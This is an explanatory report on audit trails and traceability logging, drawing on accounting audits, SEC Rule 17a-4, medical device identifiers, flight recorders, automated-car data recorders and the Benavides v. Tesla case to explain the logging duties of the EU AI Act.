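# Audit trails and traceability logging as requirements for AI systems

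## Audit trails in accounting and traceability in medical devices

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which someone who was not present can reconstruct what happened, what changed and who authorised it. Accountants, implant makers and airlines, whose flight recorders are the best-known example, had to keep such records long before anyone asked for them from artificial intelligence. After a loss or an injury, investigators have to work from records made by people who often have an interest in the outcome. For example, a bookkeeper who stole money may also have written the ledger, and the manufacturer of a broken implant holds its production files. Record-keeping rules therefore cover what to write down, who keeps the record and for how long, who may read it, and how a reader can tell whether somebody changed it afterwards.

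An event is one thing worth recording, such as an input, an output, a change of version or an approval. A log is a record of events that a system makes automatically as it runs. An audit trail links events to their sources and to the people who authorised them, so that an outsider can check them. A log that doesn't identify who approved anything is not yet an audit trail, however many entries it has. Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to what produced it, and a component forward to everything it affected. The retention period is how long someone must keep a record before deleting or overwriting it. A tamper-evident record lets a reader detect later changes, though it may not prevent them. One way to build such a record is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it.

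### One invoice, two directions of checking

Suppose a company buys $2,400 of office supplies. An employee raises a purchase order, a manager approves it, and someone in the stockroom signs for the delivery. When the invoice arrives, a clerk compares it with the order and the delivery record and posts $2,400 to the supplies account in the general ledger, the company's master record of transactions. At the end of the year, the accountants combine that account with several others into one line of the published accounts, perhaps "administrative expenses". An auditor needs to be able to trace that line, which is all a shareholder sees, back to the delivery of the supplies.

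The backward check is called vouching. Accounting Terms Lexicon, an online glossary, illustrates it with an expense of the same size. The auditor picks the entry from the ledger, finds the invoice and compares the supplier and the amount, then looks for the manager's approval and evidence that the goods arrived. If the documents agree, the entry is real. An invented expense should fail at one of these steps, because whoever invented it would also have had to forge the order, the approval and the delivery record.

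Vouching cannot find an expense that nobody entered. To find one, the auditor has to start from the documents and trace them forward to the ledger, which AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* describes as a test of completeness. Fieldguide, an audit software company, gives the example of a file with 40 invoices, each matched to its purchase order, delivery record and bill. The file looks complete, but another invoice is sitting in someone's inbox and was never entered in the ledger. Checking 400 invoices would not find it, because the auditor drew the sample from the ledger. A better test is to check payments the company made after the year ended, some of which will settle bills from before then.

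The accountancy body ACCA, which reviews the work of audit firms, listed as one of the common deficiencies that auditors took their sales samples from ledger reports when they should have started from sales orders or till rolls. In accounting and well beyond it, a check for missing records needs a second source created independently of the record being checked, and securing the first record, however well, does not provide one.

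### What Rule 17a-4 guarantees

In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, preserve their records. *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), published by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, sets out the current text. A firm must keep its ledgers and daily trade records for at least six years and its business communications for at least three, with both in an easily accessible place for the first two years. It must keep records on the terms of a customer's account for six years after the account closes, and its articles of incorporation and minute books for as long as the firm or any successor exists.

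The rule long required firms to store electronic records in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" or WORM. An amendment that the SEC adopted in 2022, with compliance due from May 2023, also lets firms keep records in an ordinary, editable system if that system maintains a complete time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted the record, the identity of any individual who took that action, and any other information needed to recreate the original.

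WORM storage guarantees that a record stays unchanged after the firm stores it. The audit-trail option allows changes but guarantees that the firm can still produce the original and show when each change happened. The SEC (2022) designed this newer option to give the same level of protection as WORM, but an examiner who relies on an audit trail has to trust that the software recorded every change, including any made by the administrators who run it. WORM storage also preserves records that were false when stored, so the rule requires firms that use it to run a separate audit system that shows accountability for what they put in and for any changes.

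The reasons for the amendment were practical. Firms told SEC staff that their working systems changed with every transaction, while the WORM archive held static snapshots used only for compliance. Examiners rarely wanted the archive because the working systems were easier to search. They asked for the WORM copy when they suspected that someone had altered a record. If a firm has since given up WORM, examiners with that suspicion must rely on the audit trail instead.

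In a 2017 petition, trade associations had asked for a looser rule, a general duty to have "appropriate systems and controls", as the derivatives regulator already allowed. The SEC refused because such a duty describes a system's design and gives an examiner no specific result to test, such as whether a firm can produce a deleted record in its original form. It made two concessions. The audit trail covers only the final records that the rules require, not drafts, so a firm whose daily list of trades updates throughout the day needs a trail only for the finished list. And after a commenter pointed out that the actor is often an automated process, the SEC kept the time stamp for automated actions but required an individual's identity only "if applicable".

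The firm must be ready to hand over a stored record immediately to the SEC, its self-regulatory organisations or a state securities regulator. A senior executive or an unaffiliated outsider must also sign an undertaking to provide the records if the firm fails to. If a cloud company owns the servers, it must file an undertaking too, one permitted version of which commits it not to impede the SEC's access.

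The most expensive failures under the rule involved messages that firms never captured, rather than records they stored badly. Staff at many firms discussed business in text messages and on apps that their employers did not record. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules* describes a letter in which SIFMA, an industry association, put the SEC's penalties in these "off-channel" cases at more than $2.2 billion. SIFMA objects that the SEC applies the rules so strictly that it gives firms no credit for good-faith efforts to comply. Part of the dispute is about the rule's wording, which covers communications relating to a firm's "business as such". ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's agenda for October included a proposal to clarify or remove that phrase.

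### Identifying and tracking medical devices

When an implant proves faulty, the urgent task is to find all the other units. *Patient perspectives on the need for implanted device information* mentions recalls of defibrillator leads and metal-on-metal hips among past problems with implants. After these recalls, doctors had to look for patients who had a particular product, sometimes years after the operation.

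The basic tool for tracing medical devices is the unique device identifier (UDI), a code that appears on the label and packaging in both readable and machine-scannable form. According to NESTcc, a US body that works on the evaluation of medical devices, the code has two parts. The device identifier names the manufacturer and model, and the production identifier gives the lot number, serial number, expiry date or date of manufacture, as available for the device. The device identifier is enough when a whole design is defective, but when a manufacturing fault affects only some units, the production identifier is needed to tell them apart from good units of the same model. A 2013 rule of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the "labeler" responsible for the UDI. The labeler is typically the manufacturer, according to FDA's *UDI Basics*.

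Under US law (21 CFR Part 821), the FDA can order a manufacturer to track where a device goes, which an identifier alone does not record. The FDA can do this if the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, if the device stays in the body for more than a year, or if it sustains life outside a hospital or similar facility. The manufacturer must then be able to locate each unit. On request, it has three working days to report who holds a unit that has not yet reached a patient, and ten working days to identify the patient for a unit that has. Hospitals and other final distributors must send the manufacturer the information it needs for this, although patients may refuse to have their names recorded. The manufacturer must keep the records for the useful life of the device, which for an implant can be far longer than the six years required for a broker's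 ledger.

A hypothetical recall shows how traceability records help a manufacturer find the cause of a fault and the other devices affected. A surgeon removes a broken pacemaker lead, the wire that connects a pacemaker to the heart, and reports its UDI to the manufacturer. The manufacturer uses the lot number to identify the batch of 200 leads, and the production file shows that a machine applied the insulation too thinly. The manufacturer then traces the rest of the batch. Warehouse records show 60 leads still in stock, which it locks away. Shipping records show that the other 140 went to eleven hospitals, whose staff find 30 on their shelves. The remaining 110 had been implanted, including the one the surgeon removed.

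The next step depends on what each hospital recorded. If a nurse scanned the barcode of every lead during the operation, the hospital searches for the lot number and calls the affected patients, say four of them. If the FDA has ordered tracking for this lead, the manufacturer should have those names as well. But a hospital that recorded only "pacemaker lead" and a billing code has to go through the notes of everyone who received any lead under that code, or warn them all. Some of those people will face worry and extra appointments over a lead that isn't defective.

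### How complete the hospital's part is

Traceability is usually weakest at the hospital. *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance* examined how one Korean hospital's electronic records captured 155 medical devices. The researchers chose the devices from official adverse-event postings because they had affected patients' health or carried a moderate or high risk. Only 41 (26.5%) appeared as barcode data, in the surgical nursing record. Another 50 appeared only as an order code, and ten as a model name stored with a medical image, in nine cases without a serial or lot number. The remaining 54 left no direct data, and for 22 of those the hospital had no record at all. These figures suggest that a search by lot number would have failed at this hospital for most of the devices. However, they come from a single hospital and count devices rather than operations, so they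 cannot show what share of patients a recall would miss.

Insurance records do not fill the gap. *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system* reports Korean results from Choi and colleagues, who examined 42,171 insurance claim codes and found that only 32.62% had any registered UDI. The codes averaged 53 UDIs each. A claim can therefore show what kind of device an insurer paid for but leave dozens of possible products.

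Some countries keep registries for particular implants, and researchers can apply the auditor's completeness test to them. *Procedure-level data linkage to drive improvement in case ascertainment* compared the Australian Breast Device Registry with hospital admissions data for the state of Victoria from 2017 to 2022. Of 25,905 first insertions of a breast implant in the admissions data, the registry held 20,494, or 79%. More than 5,400 were missing, which the registry alone could not have shown. Some of the gap arose because the registry collected data from only 59% of the public hospitals that did such operations and 86% of the private ones. The comparison counted procedures, so it does not show how many of the registry's entries had a correct lot number.

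American law has long put most of the burden on manufacturers. The software that hospitals use for patient records needs a field for an implant's unique device identifier (UDI) to gain federal certification, but certification does not oblige anyone to fill it in. *AHRMM's BUILD Report on Implementation of UDI for Implantable Devices*, which drew on interviews and a survey of hospital systems that had adopted UDIs, reported that electronic capture at the point of care was not routine across US health care. On April 14, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) proposed that hospitals attest to recording implants' UDIs, as part of a programme that ties payment incentives to the use of health information technology. A post by the vendor Symmetric Health Solutions is titled *CMS Just Made UDIs a Compliance Requirement*, but the rule was only a proposal. Even if the rule were made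 final, the attestation would be the hospital's own statement that it records the identifiers.

The European Union has gone further on both sides. Its Medical Device Regulation requires the two-part identifier and, as *The European Medical Device Regulation* explains, also requires hospitals to have systems for recording it for class III implants, which are high-risk devices. The central database, EUDAMED, arrived late, and registering devices in it became compulsory on May 28, 2026. *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), from the Irish regulator HPRA, gave manufacturers until November 28 to enter products that were already on the market. A new device must now be in the database before the first unit goes on sale. EUDAMED and its American counterpart describe products but don't list who received them. Hospitals, national registries, or manufacturers under a tracking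 order still hold the records that link a lot number to a person.

Accounting and device traceability thus record different facts about the same object. In the pacemaker example, the hospital's accounts show that it bought ten leads, what it paid and which manager approved the order. An auditor could confirm all of this without learning which patient has which lead. The device record shows which patient has each lead, but not who at the factory approved the machine setting that made the insulation too thin. AI systems need both kinds of record. A company that discovers a fault in one version of a model has to find every customer and product that used that version, much as the lead's manufacturer did. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know who approved the model's use, and on what evidence, needs records closer to the accountant's.

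## Flight recorders and the recorders in automated cars

An airliner carries two recorders, and both make logs in the strict sense because they run automatically, whatever the crew is doing. The flight data recorder stores instrument readings, control positions and engine data, most of them several times a second. US rules require at least 88 such parameters, up from 29 before 2002. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound from the pilots' headsets and from a microphone on the overhead panel between their seats. This sound may show why a pilot took an action captured by the data recorder, such as pulling back on the controls. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators listen not only to speech but also to engine noise, stall warnings and stray clicks, which help them work out engine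 speed, system failures and the time of each event.

Manufacturers build both units to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and temperatures above 1,000°C. The steel or titanium cases usually sit in the tail, which is more likely to survive a crash. They are bright orange, despite the name "black box", and carry a beacon that pings for up to 30 days under water.

David Warren, a scientist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, proposed recording voices along with instrument readings in a 1954 report, and built a prototype within a few years. Aviation authorities showed little interest until 1958, when the secretary of Britain's Air Registration Board saw the device on a visit and arranged a demonstration in Britain. Britain required data recorders on large new turbine airliners in 1965 and on other types the next year. By 1967 the United States required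 both voice and data recorders on commercial aircraft.

Airlines also analyse data from flights on which nothing went wrong. They usually take it from a second, easily removed recorder so they don't have to open the crash-protected one. Software scans each flight for values outside set limits, such as excessive speed at 500 feet on approach. One fast approach means little, but if forty crews in a month come in too fast on the same runway, the airline has reason to review the approach procedure. International standards require this kind of monitoring from airlines that fly larger aircraft. In the United States it is voluntary, and the FAA promises not to use data from an approved programme against pilots except for criminal or deliberate acts. Without such a promise, pilots would have good reason to resist the monitoring.

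### The two-hour loop

A voice recorder has limited memory and records over its oldest sound. For years, US rules required it to keep at least the last two hours. If a crash cuts the power, the recorder stops and those two hours survive. But if the aircraft lands safely, the recorder keeps running until someone switches it off, and after two hours it has recorded over the emergency. The old rule therefore preserved recordings of crashes better than recordings of near misses, after which the aircraft may be due to leave again within the hour.

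On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody stopped the voice recorder in time, and it overwrote the audio of the whole emergency. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US air accidents, had to rely on the crew's memories of what they had said to each other. The audio could not have explained why the panel came off, though. The bolts that should have held it were missing when the aircraft left the factory, and Boeing could find no record of its workers removing and refitting the panel, so the investigators also lacked an audit trail of that work.

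The NTSB had been asking for longer recordings since 2018, following an incident at San Francisco in July 2017. An Air Canada crew with clearance to land on a runway lined up with a taxiway instead, descended to 100 feet and flew over airliners waiting there before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. The NTSB's 2018 report listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 with overwritten recordings, and in January 2024 the agency told the Department of Transportation that the problem had hampered at least 14 investigations since then.

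The FAA's rule, published on February 2, 2026, raises the minimum recording time to 25 hours for newly built aircraft that must carry a voice recorder. It applies to airliners and other transport aircraft that have 30 or more seats and were built since May 16, 2025, a date Congress had already set. The requirement starts in February 2027 for heavier aircraft with fewer seats and in February 2029 for lighter ones. European rules have required 25 hours on new aircraft above 27 tonnes since 2021, so recorders with that capacity already existed.

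Longer recording adds little cost. The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder would cost at most about $5,209 extra, and that the total over 20 years would be $69.7 million, discounted at 7% a year. It could not estimate how many accidents the longer recordings would prevent, but it calculated that the rule's benefits would match its costs if it prevented five deaths over that period, using the Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per life.

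A 25-hour recorder would not have saved every lost recording. The FAA's list of overwritten events includes a loss of pitch control on takeoff from Austin in 2013, with a four-day delay in notification. An airliner in normal service would probably have recorded over the event by then, even with 25 hours of memory. Longer memory gives people more time to realise they need the recording, but somebody still has to report the event and preserve the recorder.

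The rule doesn't cover aircraft already in service. The NTSB and the recorder manufacturer L3Harris asked the FAA to include them, but the FAA declined, partly because it estimated that the equipment alone would cost about $582 million for 23,273 aircraft. The NTSB counted 13,500 aircraft and L3Harris counted 8,243. The FAA attributed most of the difference to small and non-commercial aircraft that the other two had left out. Congress had already passed a law in May 2024 that gives operators of airliners and similar aircraft six years to retrofit them with 25-hour recorders.

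### The pilots' objection

Thirty-seven commenters on the proposal, including several pilot unions, raised privacy concerns. They worried that employers would misread casual remarks, and that pilots who expected this would say less to each other. That would also be a safety problem, because crews catch mistakes by speaking up. Some also pointed out that a 25-hour recording includes earlier flights unrelated to the incident. The Independent Pilots Association said that other countries use recordings to bring criminal cases over accidents.

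The FAA replied that its regulations already forbid it to use a recording to impose a civil penalty or take action against a pilot's licence, and that it knew of no case in which it had misused one. Federal law also stops the NTSB from releasing the audio, so the public gets only a transcript of the parts the board considers relevant. But the FAA has no control over what an owner does with a recorder's contents once it returns the recorder, and it told the unions to take their concern about employers to the airlines. The FAA went ahead because Congress had required the change for some new aircraft and because it judged that the value to investigators outweighed the loss of privacy.

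### Who was driving?

The voice recorder captures people deciding what to do. In a car that drives itself for part of a journey, investigators first have to establish whether a person was in charge at all. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that can keep their lane, speed and distance on a motorway while the driver attends to something else. The driver has to take over when the car asks. Any such car must carry a "data storage system for automated driving", which makes an entry each time one of these things happens:

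- the driver switches the system on or off, or overrides it with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator;
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason, such as the end of the motorway, a fault, or a driver who has unbuckled or stopped responding;
- the system reduces or ignores the driver's input;
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends;
- the system begins to bring the car to a stop because nobody has taken over;
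- the car detects a collision, or something triggers its ordinary crash recorder;
- the system or the vehicle fails severely.

Each entry carries the date and the time, accurate to within a second. The regulation leaves the retention period to national law, but a note equates 2,500 entries with about six months of use. Six months is also the minimum retention period for logs under the EU AI Act. When the memory is full, the recorder deletes the oldest entries first. German law requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation and explain how to read it through a standard interface. The data must also survive a crash as severe as those in official impact tests.

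An ordinary event data recorder, which most new cars have, is triggered by a crash and saves speed, braking, accelerator position and seat-belt use for roughly the last five seconds. Suppose a car on a motorway runs into stationary traffic at 14:02:16. The event data recorder shows that nobody braked, but not whose job it was to brake. The storage system shows that the car issued a request for the driver to take over at 14:02:10 and that the driver had not yet responded. Under the regulation, the automated driving system must keep driving during that request and waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car, so it was still driving at impact. Neither record contains the camera images. A court deciding whether the software should have detected the traffic needs much more data, which the manufacturer usually holds.

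### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road throughout, and Regulation 157 does not cover it. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

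When a Tesla crashes, its Autopilot computer gathers the relevant data into a file that the company calls a snapshot. The snapshot from this crash included sensor video, messages from the car's internal network and the event data recorder's output, according to Electrek (2025), a news site that accused Tesla of deceiving the police and the plaintiffs. Tesla can use a snapshot to produce an "augmented" video that marks the objects the software detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers straight after the crash and received an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice for Tesla's cars.

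About two months later, Cpl. David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, at a meeting one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told Riso the data was corrupted. The technician later testified to never having switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. This mattered because starting the computer can trigger software updates that overwrite deleted files. The police then kept both computers for five years without being able to read the evidence on them, and relied for help on Tesla, whose product they were investigating.

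The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed. Tesla told the court that it normally finds a snapshot by looking up one of two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It repeated in court that it had nothing more to produce. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol, and that October their experts recovered the whole snapshot from the Autopilot unit, along with proof that Tesla had received it. A hacker known online as greentheonly found the snapshot and, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, needed only minutes with a copy of the unit's memory. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all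 along.

The plaintiffs said that Tesla had hidden the file and tried to destroy it, and asked for judgment in their favour without a trial on the defect. A Tesla software engineer had testified that someone at the company probably took "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless found too little evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately. She blamed the company's "negligent failure" to find the data, noted that the plaintiffs had it well before the trial, and ordered Tesla to pay their costs from the dispute. On her finding, a complete, correctly transmitted and safely stored record can still be useless to an investigation for more than five years because a search of the index doesn't find it.

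A much simpler record could have settled some of the argument. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of making false statements, including that Autopilot had not been on before the crash. A storage system like the one in Regulation 157 would have recorded whether it was on in one line and McGee's foot on the accelerator in another. But the central question was what the car had detected, and answering that required the snapshot. In the video the plaintiffs' side made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, which at 62 mph is a little under two seconds and a little over one. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the same video showed that McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road.

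### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as accepting two main claims: that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive.

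Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) blames the crash entirely on McGee, who had overridden the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator and admitted that he would not have crashed had he been paying attention. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that it had repeatedly warned drivers about the system's limits. Smith called the company "clumsy" in its handling of the data but denied any impropriety, and told the jury that Tesla would never have thought to hide evidence that helped its own case. According to the motion, the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted.

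Tesla also said that the evidence about its handling of the data made the trial unfair, and that three witnesses testified about nothing else. The judge ruled that this evidence had no bearing on punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the missing file added to the award. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' main expert on liability, told the press she thought the jury meant the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up, though the judge had found insufficient evidence of one. Tesla quoted Cummings's remark in its request for a new trial.

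Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, several outside groups filed arguments supporting Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, warned that the judgment would discourage manufacturers from adding safety technology. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a filing by the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

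Families in future cases may not be able to get the data the way the plaintiffs did. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that the same extraction would be impossible after a crash today. The NTSB reads an aircraft's recorder in its own laboratory after an accident, but investigators of a crash like the one at Key Largo would have to ask the manufacturer for the data.

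## Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets one logging duty for high-risk AI systems in many industries, whereas brokers, implant makers and airlines each follow record-keeping rules specific to their industry. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as hiring or credit, as sensitive, or if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Aircraft and cars mostly stay under their own industries' rules. The Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for a non-personal purpose. For example, a software company that sells a CV-screening tool is its provider, and an employer that buys the tool is a deployer.

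### What the system must record

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its life, so the provider has to build logging into the product. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which a change to it may amount to a "substantial modification";
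- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The annotated text at artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system" but gives most providers no list of events to log. Each provider has to work out what is appropriate for its own system, such as a credit model or a hiring tool. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, specifies exactly which events carmakers' recorders must capture.

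The exception is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, usually at a distance and without their involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. These systems' logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the results. Because the minimum covers only input that produced a match, an investigator could use such logs to look for false matches but not for wanted people the system failed to recognise. Storing every face that passed the camera would make those failures traceable, but it would greatly intrude on the privacy of passers-by.

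### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, and each has to keep only the logs under its own control. If an employer uses a hiring tool over the internet, most of the logs may be on the provider's servers, but the provider may have none if the employer runs the tool on its own machines. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

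Article 21 requires providers to give a national authority access to the logs they control if it makes a reasoned request. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain records through the authority that supervises products on the market. The amendment also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies to retain data and documents, but only for the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems from companies that also developed the underlying general-purpose model and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. None of these provisions lets the person affected by a decision read the logs, although Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation from the deployer.

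Logs are separate from the technical documentation, which Article 18 requires the provider to keep for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation includes the system's intended purpose, its version, how that version relates to earlier ones, and how the system interacts with other software. Nine years after a hiring tool's launch, an authority could still learn what the provider designed it to do, but probably not how it scored a particular applicant.

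Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have documentation duties but no equivalent of Article 12's logging requirement. Article 53 requires them to keep an up-to-date description of the model, including how they trained and tested it, and to supply information to companies that build products on it. Article 55 also requires providers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to document their adversarial tests and any serious incidents. Providers of many open-source models are exempt from Article 53's documentation duties.

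A company that builds a high-risk system on another developer's model must ensure that the whole system complies with the Act. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026), a study conducted with a bank's software and compliance teams, found that such a company may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The Act requires the company and the developer to agree in writing on what information and access the developer will supply, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaching this duty.

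### A rejected applicant complains

Suppose that in January 2028 a software company starts selling a CV-screening tool built on another company's language model. The tool works in the stages that Punzi and colleagues describe. It extracts facts from each CV, converts them into a form it can compare with the job description, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

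On March 3, an employer rejects an applicant whom a hiring tool scored at 41 out of 100. On November 3, she hears that several other applicants over 50 also failed to reach the shortlist, and she complains of discrimination. If the employer and the provider kept their logs for only the six-month minimum, they could have deleted them in early September.

| Record | Likely holder | Minimum period under the Act | After eight months |
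|---|---|---|---|
| Version and settings of the tool in March | Provider | Six months | May be gone |
| Facts the tool extracted from the CV, and any errors | Provider | Six months | May be gone |
| Score, rank and cut-off for the shortlist | Provider or employer | Six months | May be gone |
| Recruiter's confirmation or change of the result | Employer | Six months, if the system logs it | May be gone, or may never have existed |
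| Technical documentation for the tool | Provider | Ten years | Should exist |
| Original CV and rejection email | Employer | None | Depends on the employer's policy |

Article 12 doesn't name any of these events, but a provider would infer most of them from the three purposes. The provider needs the version to tell whether someone has modified the tool, and the errors to notice that the tool is misreading CVs. The employer needs scores and shortlists to monitor whether the tool rejects older applicants more often. But a provider could satisfy these purposes without storing the full CV or every intermediate answer from the language model.

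The missing logs might have settled the complaint by showing, for example, that the tool misread the two-column layout of her CV and dropped ten years of experience. An investigator could then have searched for other applicants affected by the same error. Without the logs, the authority can ask the provider to run the CV through the tool again, if the employer still has a copy. The new score proves little if the provider has changed the model since March, or if the model gives different answers to the same input. Testing the current version on many CVs could show whether it discriminates now, but not why this applicant scored 41.

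The evidence survives only if someone acts before it is erased, as with a cockpit voice recorder that overwrites itself every two hours. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, but an applicant who gets a standard rejection email has little reason to suspect an error.

### The case for deleting logs and the case for keeping them

A full log of a vacancy with 500 applicants would hold the work histories and scores of 499 people the employer did not hire. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it, and longer storage gives people more chances to steal the data or use it for something else. The AI Act allows for this concern by applying its six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law.

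Companies may, however, need the logs to defend themselves. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, warns that without robust logs a company may find it impossible to demonstrate compliance. The AI Office can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement, and longer if the infringement continues. For a system under the Office's supervision, a company that keeps logs for only the minimum six months could therefore still face a fine four and a half years after deleting them. Discrimination is also easier to detect across thousands of decisions than in one, and a provider that deletes its logs twice a year has fewer decisions to compare.

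A provider could keep different parts of a log for different lengths of time. It might delete the CV text after six months but keep the score, version number and error messages under a code. That would preserve most of the data it needs for statistical checks, but the woman in the example would benefit only if someone also kept the key linking her name to the code.

Logs must be kept for at least six months, but the main test is whether the retention period is appropriate to the system's purpose. An employer that regularly receives complaints eight months after rejecting applicants would have difficulty defending a six-month period. No court has yet tested this argument, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

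### What the draft standards add

The EU relies on technical standards to turn the Act's general wording into instructions for engineers. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards body CEN is writing a standard for Article 12, prEN 18229-1, and sent a draft to its members for comment in May 2026.

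CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition is narrower than the everyday one. In the hiring example, logs could meet it by showing that the approved version was screening CVs for the kind of job it was meant for, even if they did not explain the applicant's score.

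The draft is more demanding about retention. The provider must assess whether any hazardous situation it has identified could cause irreversible harm. If so, it must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even when the person affected is unaware of it. If a provider treats the discriminatory rejection of a job applicant as irreversible because the job has gone to someone else, it would have to keep logs for well over six months. If it decides that the applicant can apply elsewhere, the rule would not apply. The provider makes this judgment itself and has a financial reason to decide that the harm is reversible.

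A second standard, the draft ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025), supplies much of the technical detail. It sets out what should trigger a log entry, what the entry should contain, and how to store logs and control access to them. Triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes, and signs that a model's performance is drifting. The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a required reference. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the Act's legal requirements.

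Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 is ready for providers to rely on. According to Smith, by June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, while prEN 18229-1 had only just gone out for comment. The StandICT directory still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft in September. The project page at DIN, Germany's standards body, dates the international standard 2026 but also lists the European version as a final draft. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on May 30, 2027 and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 on June 14. If CEN meets those dates, providers of hiring tools will have about six months to apply the finished texts.

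### When the duties begin

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards were late. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and set it at August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation left the wording of Articles 12, 18, 19, 21 and 26 unchanged. Machinery now falls under its own law, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that law, including log retention, by August 2028.

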